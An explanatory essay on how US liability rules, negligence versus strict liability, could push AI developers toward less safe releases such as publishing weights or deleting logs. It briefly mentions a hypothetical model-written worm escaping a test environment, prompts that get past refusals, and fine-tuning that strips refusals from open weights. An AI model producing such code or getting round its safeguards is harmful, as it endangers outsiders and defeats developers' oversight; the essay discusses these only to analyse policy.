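# How liability rules for AI could push developers toward less safe release choices

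## What does a developer decide when it releases a model, and which liability rules apply?

Liability law determines who pays when one party's activity injures another. In the United States, most liability law for accidents is tort law, a largely judge-made body of rules that lets injured people sue for compensation. Tort law covers AI developers just as it covers drivers and factories, and the prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to take care. The strength of that reason depends partly on how a developer chooses to release its model. If the model runs on a wealthy company's servers, an injured person who can trace the injury there has someone to sue, but they may have no one to sue if the same model runs on a stranger's computer. Rules that should make developers careful could therefore, under some conditions, push them toward releases that do more harm.

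### Four release modes

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without the developer's help or consent. When a developer releases a model, it is largely deciding who gets the weights and who can only send the model requests.

Under internal use only, only the developer's own staff and software run the model, but it can still cause harm. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describe a hypothetical case in which researchers ask a new model to write a computer worm to test its abilities. The worm escapes the test environment and eventually damages property around the world.

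Private access lets chosen parties, such as outside safety testers or a business partner, use the model. Some get only a connection to the developer's servers and others get a copy of the weights, which greatly affects what the developer can do later. Hosted access lets customers in general use the model through an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay on servers the developer owns or rents. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are offered this way. Open-weight release means publishing the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 3 in 2024.

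| Release mode | Log use | Filter requests and answers | Patch | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private access, through the developer's servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private access, with a copy of the weights | Only if the partner cooperates | Only if the partner cooperates | Only if the partner installs the new version | Only if the partner deletes its copy |
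| Hosted access | Yes, within its privacy promises | Yes | Yes, for all users at once | Yes, for one user or for all |
| Open-weight release | No | No | New version possible, but old copies keep working | No |

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing its weights. Anyone with a copy can then remove the refusals, often cheaply, by training the model a little further (fine-tuning). Other companies that host the model may add their own logs and filters, but users who dislike these can switch to another host or run the model themselves.

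Controls on hosted models also fail. Users find prompts that get around refusals, filters miss some misuse, and an intruder might steal the weights. But a host that learns of a new abuse can change the model for every user the next day. Many developers move a model through several release modes in turn, and publishing the weights is the only step they cannot reverse.

Here, one way of releasing a model is "less safe" than another if it leads to higher expected harm, meaning the chance of harm times its size, added up over the ways harm could happen. The comparison applies only to releases of the same model, since a weak model with published weights may well be safer than a powerful one behind a company's filters.

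A less safe release may still be the better choice overall if its benefits justify the risk. With open weights, security researchers can study a model without asking permission, small firms can build on it without depending on a competitor, and a hospital can run it on site so that patient records never leave. Publishing the weights might even lower expected harm if outsiders find and fix enough flaws, and it adds little risk when equally capable weights are already online, so open-weight release is not by definition the less safe choice.

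### Why harm to outsiders is the difficult case

A customer who dislikes a model can complain or switch to another, but a bank that loses money to a thief who used the model has no dealings with the developer. Economists call such harm an external cost because it falls on people outside the transaction and isn't included in the price or the developer's accounts. A developer that looked only at its profits would spend too little on preventing it.

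Liability is meant to move that cost back to the developer. If the developer has to compensate the bank, it can avoid that expense by preventing the theft. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes this as a direct financial incentive to identify risks, test for them and build protections before release.

Regulation can pursue the same end by requiring precautions in advance, and van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose it over tort law if they had to pick one. They see tort law as a stopgap until regulation arrives and a supplement afterwards. They think tort law has some advantages, including that courts can judge each case on its facts while the technology changes, and that an industry would find it harder to capture many courts in many states than one agency.

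### Negligence, strict liability and products liability

The default rule is negligence, under which an injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The best-known account of reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. Under Hand's test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). The more exact form of the test compares the burden of an extra precaution with the expected harm it would prevent.

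Suppose a filter against misuse costs a developer $800,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $200 million harm from 1% to 0.5%. The filter prevents $1 million of expected harm each year, more than it costs, so reasonable care includes installing it.

Juries rarely make calculations like these. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, courts draw on precedent and expert opinion. Courts often treat violating a relevant safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and they give similar weight to failing to follow industry standards. The duty of care covers developing and storing a model as well as releasing it, so negligence rules can apply to all four release modes.

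Strict liability makes the injurer pay for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. American courts apply it to a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives near people's homes or keeping a wild animal. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society and how common it is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but courts are reluctant to add to the list. Courts also typically decline to impose this kind of liability on the maker of a dangerous object after it has left the maker's possession, which would matter a good deal for published weights.

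Products liability covers harm from defective products sold or distributed commercially. Lawyers often describe it as strict, though only part of it is. A design defect claim, for instance, commonly depends on whether the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design, which is close to the question in a negligence case. The mix of strict and negligence-like rules varies from state to state.

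The reach of products liability also varies with how a model is released. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses four limits on its scope: the storage and transmission of weights, open-source release, private access, and internal deployment. Products liability therefore fits ordinary hosted access best.

### What the victim has to prove

In a negligence case, the victim must prove breach, meaning that the developer's actions or omissions fell short of reasonable care. Much of the evidence is in the developer's own files. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who defends negligence as the main rule for AI, argues that courts should ease this burden in some cases. If a model behaves in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of breach. He draws an analogy to an existing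 doctrine in products liability.

Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove breach but must still prove causation, the link between the developer's conduct and the injury, which may be hard to do with AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. Even a victim who does learn this may find that several other parties were involved, including the company that fine-tuned the model and the person who used it. If the developer hosts the model, its logs can sometimes provide the missing evidence, but it has no such logs when someone runs published weights on their own computer.

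Courts tend to excuse a defendant when a third party deliberately misused its product in an unforeseeable way. AI companies would struggle to call serious misuse unforeseeable, since many of them acknowledge that it could happen. But courts can interpret foreseeability broadly or narrowly, and some have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect the states to differ over AI liability as they have over gun liability.

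A victim who wins receives compensatory damages, which cover the loss. Courts may add punitive damages if the defendant acted recklessly or maliciously. A company can't pay more than it has, and judges sometimes find ways to limit liability for very large harms because they consider enormous liability unfair. Most viable claims settle before judgment, sometimes after years.

### Expected liability

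These elements combine into a quantity that a developer can compare across release modes:

**expected liability = p × q × D**

The developer's expected liability is *p* × *q* × *D*, where *p* is the chance that the release causes harm, *q* is the chance that the developer has to pay if harm occurs, and *D* is the amount it would pay. Expected harm is *p* × *H*, where *H* is the full size of the loss. The two are equal only if the developer always pays in full when harm occurs.

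In the earlier example of the developer with the $800,000 filter, *p* is 1% and *H* is $200 million without the filter, so expected harm is $2 million a year. If victims would succeed half the time and the company could pay at most $100 million, its expected liability is 0.01 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $500,000, which is a quarter of the expected harm.

The filter halves *p*, which saves the company $250,000 under strict liability. Under negligence it might save the whole $500,000, because a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing. Under either rule, the company loses money by installing a filter that is worth $1 million to society. If payment were certain and complete, the filter would save the company $1 million under strict liability and $2 million under negligence, so installing it would be profitable under both rules.

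A developer can lower its expected liability by making harm less likely, which is the purpose of the rules. It can also lower *q*, for example by making harm hard to trace, or lower *D* by keeping few assets where a court can reach them. Neither step makes victims safer, and if it also raises *p*, they are worse off.

The formula leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and the developer's own wish not to hurt people, any of which may matter more than expected damages. It also treats the three quantities as known, when for a new model they are guesses whose accuracy depends partly on how much the developer chooses to test. Ramakrishnan thinks the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and therefore calls liability without regulation "in certain respects perverse".

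### The law as of December 2026

Most claims over physical injury or property damage still start with common-law negligence. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents settle how careful an AI developer has to be or who pays for the acts of a rogue AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself). Part of the difficulty is that the developer and the user both shape what the agent does.

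The most cited ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal trial court in Florida treated the app as a product for her claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. A year earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had found that software outside a physical product was not usually considered a product. The Florida court ruled on a motion to dismiss, before any trial of the facts, and other courts are free to disagree. The case involved hosted access, so it leaves open how a court would treat weights that a developer gives away.

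Three states have enacted statutes for the largest developers, and all three deal mainly with disclosure and audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover the security of unreleased weights, report serious incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

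Fines under these laws do not compensate victims, but the laws may still affect damages suits, because a plaintiff can use a developer's violation as evidence of negligence.

The Trump administration has said it prefers liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In October, a White House task force told developers to report incidents and remedy the harm or face unspecified consequences.

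Existing law may be inadequate because the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to show for anyone when an agent acts on its own. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, as saying that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, yet nobody would be liable under current law.

Several proposals in Congress would change the liability rules. One is the CLAIM Act, a draft that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in October 2026. It would impose strict liability, making developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

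Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a narrower bill on hacking by AI agents. Accounts differ on its standard of fault. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes liability for reckless design, with users liable for reckless deployment, whereas Stanciuc describes liability for failing to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. Recklessness is considerably harder to prove than a lack of reasonable care. It was also unclear in early October whether the bill had been introduced. Roll Call called it upcoming, but Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported the same day that the senators had introduced it.

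Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin also sponsor the AI LEAD Act. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal products-liability claim, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. That would settle nationally the question that the Florida court answered for one case. Private parties, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the act would override state law only where the two conflict.

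Other drafts rely on regulation. In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models, let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. No text was public then (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary might also gain the power to demand proof of reasonable precautions (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). If only the government could enforce the duty of care, it would give victims no new legal claim.

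In a June draft, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed overriding state laws on model development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They later introduced part of the draft as a bill, which covers audits and transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). How far any such override would affect ordinary tort claims would depend on its wording.

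None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats then take control, and Trahan's office plans to pursue liability legislation, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats could also try to attach AI provisions to bills that Congress must pass every year.

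## Does strict liability reduce risky releases, or useful ones as well?

The standard economic case for strict liability, the rule in the CLAIM Act draft, comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) distinguishes how carefully people do something (the care level) from how much of it they do (the activity level). A motorist can lower the risk to pedestrians by watching the road and by driving less. Negligence rules can produce the right amount of care, but they do little about the amount of driving.

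### Why careful developers might still release too much

In Shavell's model, *x* is the injurer's care and *y* is its level of activity. Each unit of activity causes expected losses of *l*(*x*), which fall as care rises. The injurer's own benefit from the activity, after paying for care, is *a*(*x*, *y*). The net gain to society is therefore

**W = a(x, y) − y × l(x)**

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for all the losses, so its net gain is the same as society's. The combination of care and activity that is best for the injurer is therefore also best for society. Under negligence, an injurer that meets the required standard of care pays nothing for the losses that remain, so it expands until further activity brings it no more benefit. Society would be better off if it stopped earlier, at the point where the extra benefit no longer covers the extra losses.

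Suppose a developer could release up to five models next year, each less profitable than the one before. For each model, a $10 million safety program reduces the expected harm to outsiders from $60 million to $40 million, so the program is worth its cost. Suppose, for now, that the developer's profit captures the whole benefit of each release.

| Model | Profit before safety costs and damages ($ million) | Profit after the safety program ($ million) | Net gain to society, after $40 million of expected harm ($ million) |
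|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 110 | 70 |
| Second | 90 | 80 | 40 |
| Third | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Fourth | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Fifth | 15 | 5 | −35 |

With no liability, the developer skips the safety program and releases all five models, for a total social gain of $25 million. Under negligence, the developer buys the program to avoid $60 million in expected damages per model. It then releases all five models because each is still profitable, and the social gain is $75 million. Under strict liability, it buys the program and releases only the first three models, and the social gain rises to $120 million. Shavell proves that this ranking holds generally for accidents between strangers.

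The result also holds for companies in a competitive market, where liability affects use through the price. If a taxi company is strictly liable for the harm when its drivers hit pedestrians, fares rise and people take fewer rides. Under negligence, fares leave out the harm from accidents that happen despite due care, so people ride too much. For hosted AI, negligence could therefore lead to too many queries as well as too many models.

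Shavell finds that the best negligence standard usually demands more care than would otherwise be worth its cost, because the extra expense discourages some of the excess activity.

The model assumes that the injurer always pays in full, which is a strong assumption for AI. If the developer expected to pay only a quarter of the harm, as in the earlier filter example, the $10 million safety program would still be worth buying under negligence, because it would remove an expected bill of $15 million. Under strict liability, the program would save the developer only $5 million, so it would not be worth buying.

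The model's simplest version also assumes that victims can't reduce risk. Shavell proves that when they can, no liability rule based on care and harm leads both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity, because they can't each bear the whole loss. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that injurers' activity usually matters more, because people already have strong reasons to avoid being maimed, whatever the law says about compensation. He concedes that this reason doesn't apply when only property is at risk. A bank that expected full compensation for being hacked, for instance, might spend less on defenses that a court would find hard to assess.

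### Can a court find the release itself careless?

The argument for strict liability is much weaker if courts applying negligence will ask whether a developer should have released its model at all. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, expects that they mostly won't. He gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court would ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have chosen a lighter car. He thinks courts in AI cases will similarly ask whether the company used well-established safety techniques.

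Weil goes further in a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes. He argues that some failures come from emergent behavior, which nobody designed and which current science cannot predict or prevent. A victim of such a failure cannot point to a precaution the developer failed to take, so "negligence doctrine has no purchase".

Ramakrishnan disagrees. He thinks releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless, and that this is a more natural description than "too much activity". He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman struck by a cricket ball, in which Lord Reid remarked that a club should not play on a ground where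 the game creates a substantial risk.

He argues that courts excuse a needless drive because social norms permit it, and that no such norm permits releasing a dangerous AI system. Juries get broad instructions about what a reasonably careful person would do, but none about activity levels. He also looked for cases in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that its model's misbehavior was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

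These authorities show that a court can condemn a release, but the standard they set is hard to meet. "Too harmful for anyone" describes a drug with no proper use, and a model that helps millions of people and occasionally helps a thief is far from that. The cricket club in *Bolton* won because the chance of a ball hitting someone was small. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law that Shavell quotes, calls negligence claims against an entire activity "uncommon". The missing defense is also weak evidence, since most of the early suits concern chatbots and suicide, where plaintiffs can easily name a precaution the company might have taken.

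But Weil's "no purchase" is also too strong. If a developer released a model after its own tests showed the model breaking into other companies' systems, a jury could call the release careless even if no one knew how to fix the problem.

Shavell's 1980 paper suggests that courts leave activity out of the standard of care because they would need to know too much, such as how many miles a particular person ought to drive. He expects courts to include it where the right level is easy to see. In the example above, releasing the fourth model loses society just $10 million, and a court could tell it was a mistake only if it had good estimates of both the model's profits and its risks. Under a negligence rule, courts would probably hold a developer liable for an outrageous release but not for one that was slightly not worth its risk.

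The same logic applies to anything else that courts leave out of the standard, such as Shavell's example of a firm's research into safety technology. For AI, such research may matter more than the number of releases. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, points out that nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe, so a rule that only requires established practices gives developers little reason to look for better ones. A strictly liable developer would gain from every reduction in harm, even through methods no court had heard of. Juries can judge a decision to release a known danger more easily than a research budget, so this part of the case for strict liability mostly holds up against Ramakrishnan's reply.

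### Benefits the developer cannot collect

The numerical example assumed that the developer collects the whole benefit of each release, but it usually won't. A model may help a researcher cure a disease, or help a small company compete with a large one, and the developer receives little of the resulting value. Economists call these external benefits, the counterpart of external costs. Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes developers pay for all of the harm when they receive only part of the benefit.

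Suppose each of the five models also brings outsiders $25 million in benefits. The fourth model now adds $15 million to society's total instead of subtracting $10 million, while the fifth still reduces it, by $10 million. Four releases would therefore be best, but strict liability leads to three and negligence to five. The social gain is $195 million under strict liability and $200 million under negligence, compared with $210 million for four releases. Negligence does slightly better here, but strict liability would do much better if the external benefits were $10 million per model.

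Shavell answers this objection in his 2018 article with the example of a blasting company. Each job causes $5,000 of harm and brings the community $1,000 of external benefits, so the company's price should rise by $4,000. Strict liability adds $5,000 to the price and negligence adds nothing. Which rule does better depends on the size of the harms and benefits, but strict liability with a subsidy of $1,000 per job would raise the price by the correct $4,000. A subsidy of $25 million per model would do the same for the AI developer, which would then release four models.

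Ramakrishnan replies that a developer also decides what each model will do. His example is questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Suppose answering them earns a developer $1 million a year, gives users and their families another $5 million in benefits they don't pay for, and causes $3 million in expected harm because a few people use the information to hurt themselves. Answering has an expected net benefit to society of $3 million, but a strictly liable developer would expect to lose $2 million, so it trains the model to refuse. The $25 million subsidy doesn't help, because the developer receives it for releasing the model whether or not the model discusses doses.

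Only a payment tied to answering dosage questions would change the decision, and it would have to exceed $2 million. Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature would create such payments for the many things a general-purpose model can do, or that an agency could administer them. He argues that under negligence the developer owes nothing if giving the answer was justified, so its interest matches society's. He expects strict liability to distort developers' choice of markets in a similar way. Since some users of consumer chatbots have mental health problems, a strictly liable developer might prefer corporate customers even if both markets were otherwise equally profitable.

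This answers Shavell's subsidy well, but in fewer cases than it seems to. Users would pay for some of the benefits in Ramakrishnan's examples. A hospital that values a diagnostic model could pay a price that includes the expected damages, which is how strict liability works in Shavell's market version. The problem is worst for free and flat-fee services, where the developer can't charge more for a risky question.

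The case for strict liability also depends on who is harmed. In the dosage example, the victims are the users themselves. Shavell's 1980 analysis gives strict liability its clearest advantage when the victims are strangers, and finds that negligence works as well when they are customers who understand the risk. Chatbot users may well misjudge the risk, so that second finding may not apply to them. Still, a strict rule limited to harm to outsiders would not cover the dosage answers. It would cover another of Ramakrishnan's examples, in which a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Under that rule or a general strict liability rule, the developer would owe the victim damages even though the harm resulted from the model teaching well.

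Weil would also use grants, tax credits and prizes to encourage the kinds of AI development that produce external benefits. He says that letting developers escape the cost of harm is a badly targeted subsidy, and the example supports him. Negligence in effect gives the careful developer $40 million per model by not making it pay for that amount of harm. This subsidy would be larger for a more dangerous model but not for a more useful one.

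He also argues that strict liability discourages innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. That is true of benefits the developer can collect. When benefits go to others, he accepts that sparing developers some of the cost could make sense if liability would eliminate benefits worth more than the harm it prevented and no better-targeted reward were available. He thinks developers can often cut risk substantially without giving up much usefulness, in which case liability mostly pushes them to do so. Nobody has measured how often AI developers can do this.

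Negligence also has a chilling effect, as Ramakrishnan admits. Trials are expensive and juries make mistakes, so a developer may have its model refuse a question even when answering would be reasonable. He proposes that judges dismiss more negligence claims early. That would protect useful capabilities, but it would also weaken his argument that juries can punish a careless release, because some claims would never reach a jury.

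Advocates of strict liability can avoid much of the external-benefit problem by narrowing the rule. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has published a model state bill that declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, but imposes strict liability only for catastrophic harm. Under such a rule, developers would seldom be liable for a model's answers to dosage questions or its programming lessons.

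Ramakrishnan objects to a related proposal, which would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities. He asks whether the ability to find flaws in sophisticated software would count as abnormally dangerous, and whether the ability to find them in simple software would too. A model that can attack networks may help defenders more than attackers, especially once similar models are widespread, and a strict rule would ignore that benefit. A rule based on the size of the harm avoids having to classify capabilities, but it would still ignore the benefit to defenders. It also applies where damages are most likely to exceed what the developer can pay.

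Without a statute to settle the question, courts might decide against strict liability. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity "of common usage" cannot count as abnormally dangerous, however risky it is. Weil has argued that training frontier models is clearly uncommon because of the computing power it takes. Ramakrishnan expects that argument to become harder to maintain as more developers build models with dangerous abilities. In his 2018 article, Shavell mainly argues against the requirement that an activity be uncommon, which he did not find in any other country. If an activity is dangerous enough to justify strict liability when one firm does it, he sees no reason to drop the rule when many firms do.

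### What happened when liability changed in other industries

Economists have studied whether liability suppresses innovation, mostly in medicine and manufacturing, by measuring patents, new products or research spending. A drop in new products could mean that firms gave up valuable inventions, or that they gave up products whose harm exceeded their benefit, as they should in Shavell's model.

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers' expected liability costs with their research spending and new products. Higher liability costs were associated with more innovation when costs were low to moderate, perhaps because firms were designing safer products, but with less innovation when costs were very high. For the average firm in the sample, liability raised the intensity of product research by 15%. If the same pattern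 holds for AI, modest liability would encourage safety research, while a rule that exposed developers to enormous awards could discourage it. However, the study compares different firms, so differences other than liability costs might explain part of the pattern.

Medical malpractice law provides some evidence in the same direction. Crotti (2016), in *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?*, reports research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo that found 14% fewer medical device patents in states that had limited malpractice liability. The drop was especially large in fields with frequent claims, such as surgery and orthopedics, likely because doctors who fear lawsuits want equipment that prevents mistakes. Liability for AI could similarly create demand for monitoring and testing tools. But the laws protected doctors, so the finding is weak evidence of how device makers respond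 to their own liability.

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo studied what medical device makers themselves did after lawsuits. The companies introduced fewer new products in the device category involved, but not in other categories, and their patenting did not slow. Litigation also appeared to make firms develop safer devices. As a check, the researchers used changes in public information about device problems and in whether federal law overrode state law, since both affected the likelihood of lawsuits. The results fit Shavell's account better than they fit a general chill on invention, but they don't show whether patients lost any worthwhile devices.

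Ramakrishnan points to vaccines, where legislation shielded manufacturers from most liability. He quotes a legal scholar who says that research then flourished and several new vaccines won approval. Vaccines suit his argument well, because each vaccinated person also protects others who pay the manufacturer nothing. The account doesn't compare vaccines with similar products whose manufacturers remained liable, so it can't show how much of the recovery came from the legislation.

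Medical implants offer the closest parallel to AI. Around 1990, a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling materials for many permanent implants, a market that had earned them very little. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, treated this jump in suppliers' risk as a natural experiment. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Innovation in implants fell sharply, but the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change significantly.

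Both sides of the AI dispute can cite that result. Weil says that fears of chilled innovation are overstated, because a technology as promising as AI will attract investment even if developers pay for its risks. The polymer companies kept inventing, but they also stopped supplying material for implants, where their possible damages far exceeded their revenue, and the resulting loss fell on implant makers and patients. Congress responded in 1998 with a law that protected most suppliers of implant materials and left the implant makers liable.

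A frontier developer is in a similar position when another company builds a medical or legal product on its model. The developer collects a small fee for each query but might face a claim for a death. Unlike DuPont with its polymers, it can monitor how customers use a hosted model and adjust the model for each of them, so it has options other than leaving the market. If those options cost more than it earned in fees, it could stop serving hospitals and keep selling programming tools, and it might still release as many new models as before.

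## Can liability make publishing a model's weights cheaper than hosting it?

A developer worried about claims from hospitals could instead publish the weights and let the hospitals run the model themselves. The developer would then have no servers handling patients' questions and no record of the answers. Ramakrishnan describes how developers could benefit from such a step, even when it makes harm more likely, because plaintiffs must prove causation.

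His example is a cyberattack. If the attacker used a hosted model, the developer's logs may contain the account, the requests and the answers. If the attacker downloaded the weights, the only record may be on the attacker's computer, and victims will often struggle to show which model was used. Publishing raises *p*, the chance of harm, but lowers *q*, the chance that the developer pays for it. Expected liability depends on the product of the two, so it can fall while expected harm rises.

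### A worked example

The figures are illustrative and in millions of dollars. A developer would earn 300 by hosting a new model and 280 by publishing its weights, since it could still sell support and related services. Serious misuse would cause 10,000 of harm to outsiders. The chance of such misuse is 1% if the developer hosts the model and 3% if it publishes the weights, because it could no longer filter requests or close accounts after publishing. Expected harm is therefore 100 with hosting and 300 with publishing. Assume the developer can pay any damages in full.

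With no liability, the developer hosts the model because hosting earns 20 more than publishing. Strict liability with perfect proof strengthens that incentive considerably, since the developer would net 200 from hosting and lose 20 by publishing. But if victims can prove causation in 90% of cases involving hosted models and only 20% of those involving published weights, expected liability is 90 for hosting and 60 for publishing. The developer then publishes, because the 30 it saves in liability exceeds the 20 it gives up in earnings.

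| Rule | Expected liability, hosted | Net earnings, hosted | Expected liability, open | Net earnings, open | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 300 | 0 | 280 | Host |
| Strict liability, perfect proof | 100 | 200 | 300 | −20 | Host |
| Strict liability, proof in 90% of hosted and 20% of open cases | 90 | 210 | 60 | 220 | Publish |
| Negligence, same proof rates, fault found in 20% of hosted and 80% of open cases | 18 | 282 | 48 | 232 | Host |

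The developer gains 10 by publishing. Expected harm rises by 200 and expected compensation falls by 30, so victims' uncompensated loss rises from 10 to 240. If the developer takes the same care in every case, strict liability with these proof rates leads to a less safe release than no liability.

Writing *R* for earnings and *H* for the size of the harm, the developer publishes under strict liability if

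**R(open) − p(open) × q(open) × H > R(host) − p(host) × q(host) × H**

Solving for the proof rate in open cases gives

**q(open) < [p(host) × q(host) × H − (R(host) − R(open))] ÷ [p(open) × H]**

In the example, the threshold is (90 − 20) ÷ 300, or about 23%. The developer publishes the weights if victims prove causation less often than that. If publishing and hosting earned the same, the threshold would be 30%, a third of the rate at which victims prove causation when the model is hosted, because open release is three times as risky.

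The share of hosted cases that victims can prove matters just as much. If they can prove 20% of open cases, the developer publishes only if they can prove more than 80% of hosted ones. If they could prove only half of the hosted cases, the developer would keep hosting, even though open cases were much harder to prove. More than 80% is a lot to expect. A host's log helps a victim who knows which company to ask, but many victims of theft or fraud will never learn that the criminal used AI. Hosts sometimes detect misuse and report it, as Anthropic did for Claude in April 2025, which could lead some victims to the evidence. Nobody has measured what share of hosted or open cases victims can prove.

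A developer that wants to leave less evidence could also keep hosting and delete its logs sooner. If that cut the hosted proof rate to 40% and left the risk unchanged, hosting would net 260, compared with 220 from publishing. But the logs also help the developer detect abuse and defend itself, and courts can punish a company that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit. Even so, liability may more often make a release less safe by leading developers to delete logs sooner than by leading them to publish weights, because a developer that keeps hosting keeps its subscription income.

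### What a fault requirement changes

Ramakrishnan uses the release problem to argue for negligence. Under that rule, a developer that chooses the riskier release mode without adequate reason is more likely to lose before a jury. He finds no similar deterrent in strict liability.

The last row of the table includes this effect. Among the cases where victims can prove causation, courts find the developer at fault in 20% if it hosted the model and 80% if it published the weights. Expected liability is 18 for hosting and 48 for publishing, so the developer hosts the model and nets 282, compared with 232 from publishing.

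That supports his conclusion, but mostly for a different reason from the one he gives. Requiring fault can only lower the publisher's ordinary damages, here from 60 to 48. The developer chooses hosting because the host's bill falls much further, from 90 to 18. It would host even if courts never blamed anyone for publishing weights, since hosting would still leave it with 282, against 280 for publishing. The jury's disapproval of open release has little effect in this example, because most victims of an open model never reach a jury.

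A negligence rule therefore helps most when a careful host can expect to escape liability. If courts found fault in 80% of cases under both modes, hosting would net 228 and publishing 232, so the developer would again publish. Ramakrishnan also overstates the case in finding that nothing discourages publishing under strict liability. The tripled chance of harm discourages it under either rule, but only weakly when victims can prove just one in five cases involving published weights.

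Punitive damages could change this. If victims can prove their case in one-fifth of open cases, and courts awarded five times the harm in those cases, the publisher's expected bill would be 300, equal to the expected harm. But courts would first have to find that the release was reckless or malicious.

### Which developers are near the threshold?

The developer weighs what publishing would save in expected liability against what it would lose in earnings. In the example, publishing saves 30 and loses 20, so the developer gains 10 by publishing. Publishing could never save more than 90, the total the developer would expect to owe in damages if it hosted the model. A developer that earned 100 more by hosting would therefore keep hosting, however hard it was to prove cases involving published weights.

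A company with a popular subscription service would lose far too much revenue by publishing its model's weights, even if doing so reduced its liability. Liability is more likely to sway developers that earn similar sums whether they publish or host. These might include a seller of chips or cloud computing, which profits when people run any model, and a small laboratory that can't afford servers for a mass audience.

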